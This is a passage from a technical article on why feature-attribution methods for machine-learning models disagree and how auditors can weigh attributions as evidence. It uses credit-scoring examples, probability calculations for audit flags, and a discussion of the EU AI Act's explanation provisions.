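Averaging scores for different quantities is harder to justify. The gradient of the credit score is (0, 1), and removal to zero gives (4, 1). Rescaling each pair to sum to 1 gives (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.2), which average to (0.4, 0.6). This average describes neither a small change, for which the job has no effect, nor a removal, for which the job matters four times as much as the guarantor. SmoothGrad with a noise width of about 1 gives the same proportions, but only by coincidence. For an applicant with three years in the job, the average is still (0.4, 0.6), while SmoothGrad at that width gives the job only about a tenth of the total.

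### Averages of several methods

In *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, Rieger and Hansen (2019) rescale each method's heatmap so that its scores sum to 1, then average the heatmaps. In a second version, they divide each pixel's scores by their standard deviation across methods plus a constant, so pixels on which the methods disagree get less weight.

To justify averaging, they assume that each prediction has one true explanation. If error is the squared distance from it, then

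error of the average = average error of the methods − average squared distance of the methods from their mean

and the average is never worse than the typical method. But this identity holds for any target, true or not. If the removal scores (0.8, 0.2) are the truth, the gradient's error is 1.28 and the removal scores' error is 0, for a mean of 0.64. The average (0.4, 0.6) has an error of 0.32. If the gradient is the truth, the two methods' errors swap and the average still has an error of 0.32. In both cases it beats the typical method and loses to the correct one.

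The average sometimes beats every method in it. Rieger and Hansen combined the gradient, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients on five image networks, and scored the heatmaps with a deletion test. The second version of the average scored 81.2 on ResNet101, compared with 77.8 for the best single method, but its lead on ResNet50 was only 81.0 to 80.9. On handwritten digits, averaging only matched the best methods. The best single method differed between networks, so an average may appeal to users who don't know which method to pick. However, one of the five heatmaps came from guided backpropagation, which mostly redraws the image, and a heatmap that draws the object well can score highly on a deletion test.

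Averages also seem harder to manipulate. Rieger and Hansen made almost invisible changes to images so that their heatmaps would resemble those of other images. The attack raised the correlation with the target heatmap by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods, but by only 0.54 for an average of three methods, even though it targeted that average.

Umang Bhatt, Adrian Weller and José Moura (2020) average over inputs instead. Their method combines the Shapley values of an input with those of its nearest neighbors in the training data, according to *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024). These scores all measure the same kind of quantity, so their average has a clear meaning, but it describes a group of similar applicants rather than one applicant.

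A recent comparison is less favorable to simple averages. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, used ten methods to rank patches of an image, merged the rankings, and masked the top 20 patches. They also tried voting rules such as the Borda count, in which each method awards points to patches according to their rank. In these results for a ResNet-18, lower scores are better:

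| Ranking | ImageNet photographs | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Borda count, all methods | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Borda count, selected methods | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The simple average did worse than the best single method on both datasets. The selected methods did better, but not on every measure. On ImageNet, the best single method still did better on a score based on changed predictions rather than accuracy (0.34 versus 0.37).

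To select methods, Xu and colleagues assume that one ranking is true and that other rankings become exponentially less likely the further they are from it. They can't observe the true ranking, so they measure distances from the merged ranking instead. This can expose a method that differs from the rest, but not a mistake that most methods share. They also report that independence matters little, because merging explanations of models trained on separate data made no meaningful difference. But using the same methods to explain separate models doesn't remove the flaws those methods share.

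### Weights chosen by a quality score

Decker and colleagues calculate new weights for each prediction instead of weighting every method equally. The weights ωⱼ can't be negative and must sum to 1. To improve faithfulness, they minimize the infidelity of the combined scores Σⱼ ωⱼφʲ, where φʲ is the attribution from method j. Infidelity is quadratic in the weights, so standard software can find the minimum. Other versions minimize how much the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly, or minimize this change and infidelity together.

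The weights were set using 50 random changes per image and tested on 200 new ones. On ResNet18, the weighted combination had an infidelity of 2.60, compared with 2.92 for the best single method and 2.93 for the simple average. The weights came from tests that replaced pixels with blurred ones, but the combination also scored best when the replacement was zero or the image's average color.

In the credit example, the optimization chooses a weight w for the removal scores (4, 1) and 1 − w for the gradient (0, 1), so the job's combined score is 4w. If the test sets features to zero, infidelity is lowest at w = 1/2, which gives (2, 1). These scores are the average slopes between zero and the input, and they predict the drops perfectly. If the test shifts features by 0.5, the best weight is w = 0, which leaves the plain gradient. Both combinations are meaningful, unlike (0.4, 0.6), but only because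 the test defines what the scores should predict. A user who has chosen the test could also fit the scores to it directly, without the two methods.

A method can score well on a criterion such as stability and still be poor. Guided backpropagation was the most stable single method on three of the four networks where Decker and colleagues tested it. This is unsurprising, because its heatmaps mostly redraw the image, so small changes to the image barely alter them. Decker and colleagues warn that a weakness common to all the methods can carry over to the combination, and they recommend using a diverse set.

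Their approach is more convincing for choosing one method's settings. They combined six versions of LIME, some of which force most scores to zero. The optimization gave these sparse versions more weight when the object filled less than 20% of the image than when it filled more than 60%. Otherwise, a user would have to choose one setting in advance for all images.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

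Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, leave the methods alone and change the model. During training, they reward the network for making the gradient and Integrated Gradients agree:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss − λ × [μs + (1 − μ)p]

Here s is the Spearman correlation between the two attributions, p is their Pearson correlation, λ is the weight on agreement, and μ divides that weight between the two correlations. The paper prints a plus sign before the second λ, but it should be a minus sign, because the term is supposed to penalize disagreement and so a higher correlation has to lower the loss.

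With λ = 0.5, the share of feature pairs that the gradient and Integrated Gradients put in the same order rose from 87% to 96% on housing data from California. Agreement also spread to methods that played no part in the training. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56% to 79%. The cost in accuracy was small, and the networks still beat linear models:

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Network trained for agreement |
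|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| California housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether the explanations remained informative by adding random features, which a good model should ignore. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one random feature in its top five for 11.8% of predictions from the ordinary network and 9.1% from the new one. On the housing data, SHAP's rate rose from 8.7% to 20.4%, but rates did not increase consistently across methods and datasets.

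The training also made the networks closer to linear. Penalizing large weights had the same effect but did not improve agreement. This makes sense because the gradient and Integrated Gradients can rank features differently even in a perfectly linear model.

Suppose a bank replaced its credit score with 2x₁ + x₂. At (2, 1), the gradient would be (2, 1) and Integrated Gradients would give (4, 1), so the two methods would now agree that time in the job matters more. Applicants with zero or two years in the job would get the same score as before, but those with one year would lose 2 points. The methods would agree because the bank had changed its scoring rule. A developer may accept such a change before deployment, but the methods' agreement doesn't help explain the old model. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus doesn't inherently make a model more interpretable.

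### Reporting only what the methods share

A more cautious option is to report only the comparisons on which all explanations agree. In a 2021 paper on consensus among uncertain attributions, Gabriel Laberge and colleagues proposed using a partial order for this, which is a ranking that leaves some pairs of features unranked.

In the invented example of a loan denial, methods A and B both put bankruptcy first, job tenure last, and income above debt. They disagree only about whether age comes before income and debt, so the partial order does not rank age against either one. The same approach works for signs. The methods agree on the sign of every feature except bankruptcy, so a report could state that bankruptcy matters most but not whether it counted for or against the applicant.

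A partial order shows the user where the methods conflict, which an average hides. But it can end up nearly empty. In the credit example, the gradient and removal to zero rank the only two features in opposite orders, so the partial order contains no comparisons. Adding a method can only remove comparisons, and a method that returned random numbers would remove many sound ones. The partial order also keeps any error that all the methods share.

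### Regions where explanations agree

Averages and partial orders don't address why methods disagree. One common reason is that methods treat interactions between features differently. Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues showed in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (2024) that this explains why many methods disagree, and they used a decision tree to divide the inputs into regions with weaker interactions.

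*GRANITE* extends this idea to correlated features. Its toy model is

f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

where x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and x₁ averages 0. The "pure" effect of x₁ is how much the expected output changes when only x₁ is known. It is 0, because the positive and negative cases cancel out. The "full" effect, which is the change from removing x₁ while keeping everything else, is 3x₁x₂. If someone analyzes the cases with x₂ = 1 separately, both effects are 3x₁. Similarly, x₄ depends on x₃, so marginal and conditional removal disagree about x₄ until someone separates the cases by x₃.

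The algorithm tries up to 40 ways to split the data on each feature, recalculates the explanations on both sides, and keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement. It then repeats this within each part and undoes splits that reduce disagreement too little. On hourly bike rentals, it separated working days from other days, because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. For individual predictions, one split left 26% to 30% of the disagreement between pure and full effects, and three levels of splits left 3% to 4%. Three levels left 11% to 16% of the disagreement between marginal and conditional removal.

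These figures compare the remaining disagreement with the original amount, not with the size of the attribution scores. The scores may also shrink as regions get smaller, because each region uses its own average as the reference. As an extreme case, suppose half of all applicants are at (0, 0) and half are at (2, 1), so that marginal and conditional Shapley values for the credit score conflict. Putting each half in its own region makes every attribution score 0, because each applicant's output equals the regional average. The methods then agree perfectly, but they don't explain why an applicant at (2, 1) has 5 points.

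A minimum region size and a limit on the number of splits reduce this danger. *GRANITE* works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. If an interaction varies smoothly, the user may need so many regions that the explanation is no longer simple.

The approach also covers only some disagreements. *GRANITE* defines disagreement as a difference caused by the removal choice or the treatment of interactions, which leaves out all errors and the difference between a gradient and a removal. The credit score has no interactions, so its pure and full effects already match, yet the gradient and removal to zero still rank the features in opposite orders.

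### Groups of features

*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, by Gabriel Laberge and Ola Ahmad, groups features that interact. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the output of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) differently between the two features, but both methods give the pair a score of 1 when it is treated as one group.

Laberge and Ahmad prove that interactions between groups of features cause disagreements both among methods such as Occlusion, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients and among faithfulness metrics. Without such interactions, a single explanation is optimal on every one of these metrics. According to an unofficial summary of the paper, their grouping procedure starts with single features or small image patches and repeatedly merges those that interact most strongly. For images, it merges only neighboring patches.

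Like *GRANITE*, this result doesn't cover the conflict between the gradient and removal to zero in the credit example. Where it does apply, grouping removes a real ambiguity. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, the total of 4 for a short credit history and high use of credit is clearly right, but there is no clearly right way to divide their joint effect between them.

Grouping features loses detail. Merging all features into one group guarantees agreement, but the group's score is just the difference between the output and the baseline output. In their slides, Laberge and Ahmad ask how to interpret a group's contribution. An applicant would want to know that fixing either of the two credit problems is enough, but a total of 4 doesn't show this.

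### What agreement is evidence of

Two methods can agree and both be wrong. Suppose half of all models rely on a hospital tag, and each method correctly identifies whether a model does 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and both methods indicate that a model relies on the tag, the probability that it does is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. If they always make the same mistakes, the probability is 70%, the same as with one method.

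Different attribution methods often make mistakes for the same reasons. LIME and KernelSHAP run the model on the same masked inputs, so both can be wrong if the network behaves strangely on those inputs. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet can agree because both reconstruct the input image. Methods can also agree on correct scores that don't answer the user's question, as they did for the two one-feature models that respond in opposite ways to a small increase in that feature.

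Agreement between methods is more informative when they measure different things. For an applicant with half a year in the job and one guarantor, the gradient is (4, 1) and removal to zero gives (2, 1). Both rank the job first, so it matters less whether the user has a small change or a removal in mind. This is useful to know even if nobody believes in a single true attribution.

If methods mostly answer different questions, disagreement should shrink when researchers remove what makes the answers differ. The results for regions and groups fit this prediction, though the percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the algorithm behind *GRANITE* chooses its splits to minimize the same disagreement that the paper reports. But *GRANITE* chose the splits on training data and measured disagreement on new data, so the pattern isn't an accident of the sample.

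If disagreement instead came mostly from independent errors around one true attribution, averaging should usually help. The evidence is mixed, since the average won in Rieger and Hansen's tests on photographs but lost in those of Xu and colleagues. Leaving out some methods improved the average, which suggests that not all methods belong in it. But these comparisons rely on masking pixels, so an average may score well because it suits the masking test. A better experiment would apply averages to a network known to rely on a planted feature, and include cases where most methods miss it.

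## Attributions as evidence in a model audit

An auditor has to decide how much an attribution should change their mind about a model, and may have to defend that decision to a developer who disagrees. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a bank's credit model uses a protected attribute, such as the applicant's sex, and an attribution method ranks sex among the top features. The auditor can use this result under either view of why methods disagree, but the work needed beforehand depends on the view.

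### How much a flag is worth

An attribution method flags a model when the method ranks the protected attribute among the model's top features. In this invented example, 10% of credit models use the attribute, and the method flags 60% of those that use it and 40% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, the method flags 60 of the 100 that use the attribute and 360 of the 900 that don't. Only 60 of the 420 flagged models use it, so a flag raises the probability that a model uses the attribute from 10% to about 14%.

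An auditor might run three methods and report a problem if any of them flags the model. If each method flags 60% of the models that use the attribute and 40% of those that don't, and the methods make independent errors, at least one of them flags 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of the models that use the attribute, but also 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4% of those that don't.

| What the auditor reports | Models that use the attribute | Models that don't | Probability that the model uses it |
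|---|---|---|---|
| A flag from one method chosen in advance | 60% | 40% | 14% |
| A flag from at least one of three methods | 93.6% | 78.4% | 12% |
| Exactly one flag out of three | 28.8% | 43.2% | 7% |
| Three flags out of three | 21.6% | 6.4% | 27% |

A reader who learns only that at least one of the three methods flagged the model should put the probability at 12%. If the auditor adds that the other two methods found nothing, the probability drops to 7%, which is lower than before the reader learned any results.

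If three methods flag the attribute, the probability that the model uses it rises to 27%, or less if the methods share assumptions. An auditor who waits for three flags also misses 78% of the models that use the attribute.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than adding methods. If a single method flagged 60% of the models that use the attribute but only 1% of the others, a flag would raise the probability that a model uses the attribute to 87%. On the distinct-questions view, the auditor can reduce false alarms by choosing a method whose definition suits the question, while on the error view, the auditor has to measure how often the method raises them.

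### Fixing the question before seeing the scores

"Does the model use sex?" can mean at least two things. The auditor may want to know whether changing only the entry for sex changes the credit score, or whether the score carries information about sex through other fields, such as occupation. Marginal removal suits the first question and conditional removal the second. Conditional removal can credit a feature that the model ignores, so a false alarm rate of 40% might only mean that someone used it to answer the first question.

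After stating the question, the auditor should fix the neighborhood, the baseline and the removal choice before computing any scores. Otherwise they can keep trying settings until one produces a flag, and that flag is no stronger as evidence than a flag from any of several methods. These settings can change the scores a great deal. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline to an average baseline could reverse the sign of most features' scores.

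Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist covers most of what the auditor then has to report. The right-hand column shows how the auditor might fill it in for the invented audit.

| Item | Entry in the bank audit |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The version now in use; log odds of repayment |
| Features and display | 20 application fields; signed scores, not rescaled |
| Baseline | 1,000 applicants drawn at random from last year |
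| Meaning of a missing feature | Marginal removal |
| Path or sampling design | Shapley values from 2,000 random orders of the features |
| Axioms met and not met | Scores add up to the change in output; an ignored feature gets 0 |
| Approximation and randomness | Random seeds; spread of the scores over five runs |
| Sanity check | Comparison with a copy trained on shuffled labels |
| Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity; change in scores between nearly identical applicants |
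| Known failures | May miss stand-ins for sex; runs the model on unrealistic applicants |

The checklist was written for research papers and omits details that an audit needs: the user's question, the rule for what counts as a flag, the date on which the auditor settled these choices, and the number of other settings the auditor tried. Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline a failure only if researchers hide their baseline or present the result as the only possible one. An auditor could try ten baselines, openly report the one that gave the most striking result, and still meet that standard.

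For high-stakes uses, Sarpong and Commey also recommend reporting several methods in parallel and analyzing where they disagree. This is sound if the auditor reports every result, as the difference between 12% and 7% in the example shows.

### Testing the method on the fault in question

Someone who sees disagreement as error will accept all this documentation but still ask whether the method works, because a method with a suitable definition and a complete checklist can miss the fault. On this view, an attribution counts as evidence only after the method has passed tests on faults like the one the auditor is looking for.

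For the bank, the auditor could train a set of credit models on similar data. In half of them, the entry for sex affects the score, which the auditor confirms by changing the entry and checking the output. In the other half, a line of code replaces the entry with a constant before it reaches the model, so it can't affect the score. A colleague who doesn't know which models are which then computes the attributions and records the flags.

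The test needs many models. With 20 of each kind, the difference between rates of 60% and 40% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 100 of each kind, the standard error is about 7 points.

Sarpong and Commey favor a similar procedure for text classifiers, using planted words that give away the label, and note that the planted task has to match the fault being investigated. This seriously limits the procedure because, in the detection experiments on images, a method could reveal one kind of fault and miss another. A method that detects a strong effect of sex in the test models may also miss a weak one in the bank's model.

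Given these difficulties, critics of attribution prefer to query the model directly. The auditor takes 300 real applications, switches the entry for sex in each, and runs the model on both versions, for a total of 600 runs. If any output changes, the model uses the entry. If none changes, the model could still use the entry for a small share of applicants. For example, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing every affected applicant if the switch changed the output for only 1% of applicants. By comparison, estimating Shapley values for a single applicant from 2,000 random orders of 20 features takes about 40,000 runs.

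Direct queries have limits too. Switching only an applicant's sex can produce an unrealistic applicant, such as a man listed as a wife in another field. The test also misses other fields that stand in for sex, so the auditor would also have to compare the scores of similarly qualified men and women. And it only works for a feature the auditor already suspects. When there are hundreds of fields, attributions could still help the auditor decide which ones to query first.

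A supporter of the distinct-questions view can rightly point out that switching one entry and recording the change is itself an attribution method, namely occlusion with the other sex as the baseline. The two views therefore largely agree on this procedure. It is convincing because the auditor chose the comparison to match the question and can repeat it on as many applicants as necessary.

### When the bank produces the explanation

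An auditor may instead receive attributions that the bank has computed. At the rates above, a model that uses the protected attribute has a 78.4% chance of going undetected by at least one of three independent methods, and a 99.4% chance with ten. If the bank tries three methods and shows the auditor one clean result, the probability that its model uses the attribute falls only from 10% to about 8.5%.

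*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, such as a company debugging its own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. In an adversarial setting, interests conflict. A bank that has refused a loan, for example, has reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge, because the applicant may use it to contest the decision. Someone who gives repeated explanations has an incentive to be truthful, since they risk losing trust if the explanations turn out false, but this incentive is weak when the applicant asks only once.

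The bank also chooses the attribution method and its settings, the kind of model, and the reference data the method compares the applicant with. Bordt and colleagues show that each choice can change the result. For one person in a census dataset, an exact version of SHAP gave a large score to the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactual explanations ranked the ninth feature highest. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even where the predictions matched.

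Reference data can have a particularly large effect. Suppose a linear model gives each applicant points for income and subtracts 10 if the applicant is a woman. Half of all applicants are women. Applicants average 40 income points overall, and women average 35. A woman with 30 income points applies.

| Reference data | Score for income | Score for sex |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −10 | −5 |
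| Women only | −5 | 0 |

Both rows are correct marginal Shapley values. The second compares her with other women, so sex can't account for the difference. But a bank that reports only this row gives the impression that sex played no part, although she lost 10 points because of it. Bordt and colleagues give a similar example with two groups, in which changing the reference data moves almost the whole attribution from one feature to the other.

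No one in these examples has to falsify anything, since every choice has a plausible justification. Providers can also deliberately manipulate explanations.

Bordt and colleagues add that an outsider may struggle to tell from an explanation whether the model learned anything. On breast cancer data, the SHAP scores of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. They judged this by looking at charts for individual patients, and SHAP may have described both classifiers accurately. Still, the result shows that a chart can look reasonable even when the model behind it is poor.

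Their recommendation follows from what an examiner needs to check an explanation. To tell whether it relates to the model at all, she must be able to run the model on inputs of her choice. But then she can look for discrimination directly with her own reference data and no longer needs the explanation. If she also has the source code and the training data, she can rule out crude tampering. She still can't prove that the bank chose the wrong method or the wrong model, because there is no single correct choice to compare with.

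Bordt and colleagues accept the main premise of the distinct-questions view. They think that complicated models have no unique true reason for a decision, and that different methods measure different aspects of the model. Yet they reach the same practical conclusion as critics of attribution, that even if every answer is correct, this offers no protection when the person who picks the question has an interest in the answer.

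Calling explanations useless once an examiner can query the model goes too far, because an explanation supplied by the bank is also a claim she can test. If the bank attributes a refusal to low income, she can enter a higher income and see whether the decision changes. If she has a limited number of queries, this may be a good place to start, provided she doesn't stop there.

### Models that agree on decisions but not on reasons

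The bank's choice of model is a separate source of disagreement. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, the single-author study from March 2026, 76.8% of pairs of models with the same predictions differed in a top-three feature. The attribution method didn't cause this conflict, since the main comparisons all used SHAP and changed only the model.

The study compared attributions from four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression, all trained on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the two attributions was below 0.5. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. For defendants whom both kinds of model rated as high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in one kind and age in the other.

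"Same predictions" here means only that all five models gave the same label. The study selected the cases where this happened, on average 68.3% of the test cases. Two models can both approve an applicant while assigning very different probabilities, and they can disagree about other applicants. Different attributions are therefore less surprising for such models than for models with identical outputs.

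The study concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement. Its main evidence is an experiment with identical training data, in which two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings, so the two seeds probably produced the same model twice. Pairs of neural networks also fit the conclusion poorly, since their average correlation was 0.55, barely above the 0.51 to 0.53 for models of different types. Part of the gap between XGBoost and logistic regression may also come from the software, because the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression.

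The finding still matters for audits. In the census data, logistic regression's top features were education, sex and age, while XGBoost's were marital status, relationship and occupation. An auditor who looks for sex among the top features would flag only the logistic regression. But the relationship field records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so XGBoost could be getting much of the same information from that field.

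An auditor should therefore insist on attributions for the exact version of the model that makes the decisions. If a bank switches to a model whose explanation looks better, the auditor must also check whether the new model behaves better. It may really have stopped using sex, which would be a good reason to switch, or it may have replaced sex with a close substitute. Querying the model directly and comparing outcomes for men and women can help distinguish these cases.

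The study proposes a reliability score, the average rank correlation between the attributions of several models that make the same prediction. When the score for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. A low score could warn a developer that the choice of model will affect the reasons given to applicants. The score is little help in judging whether an attribution accurately describes the deployed model, which may differ from the others for good reason.

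### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains two provisions that bear on explanations, and neither prescribes feature attribution. One is Article 13, which covers the design of high-risk systems. The draft that Bordt and colleagues analyzed required these systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Bordt and colleagues thought this didn't necessarily require explaining individual decisions, and they noted that the draft didn't specify what transparency meant technically.

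According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organization that uses a high-risk system to make an individual decision with significant effects on them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, separately requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

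The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, changed when the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, take effect. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 to products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterward, so a bank's existing credit model could stay outside the Act for years.

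Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, Article 86 has applied since the general date of August 2, 2026, because it isn't on the list of postponed provisions. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed to December 2027. It is therefore uncertain how much an applicant can demand before then.

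It is also unclear whether an attribution would satisfy Article 86. A list of scores might count as the main elements of a decision, but the article doesn't specify which baseline to use or how to remove features. BEUC, the European consumer organization, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An attribution that compares a woman only with other women would fail that test. Günther and colleagues, who proved that common explanations of complex models can be uninformative, find it hard to imagine that current methods would be appropriate under the Act. These are the views of an advocacy group and computer scientists, and courts may decide otherwise.

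Article 86 also places explanations in the kind of setting that worried Bordt and colleagues, because the organization that made the decision provides the explanation and the recipient usually can't run the model to check it. An auditor with query access can do much more to check an explanation than the person the right is meant to protect.

It is unclear how often auditors rely on attribution in practice. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* claims that audits typically report a model's accuracy and its SHAP values, but it cites only the GDPR and a 2017 article on counterfactual explanations, not a survey of audits. It is also unclear how much attribution contributes to system cards, the reports that developers publish about new AI models. Many of these reports describe large language models, for which Sarpong and Commey consider attribution largely an open problem. The same prompt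 can produce different answers, calculating gradients takes a lot of computation, and it isn't obvious whether to score words, passages or whole documents.
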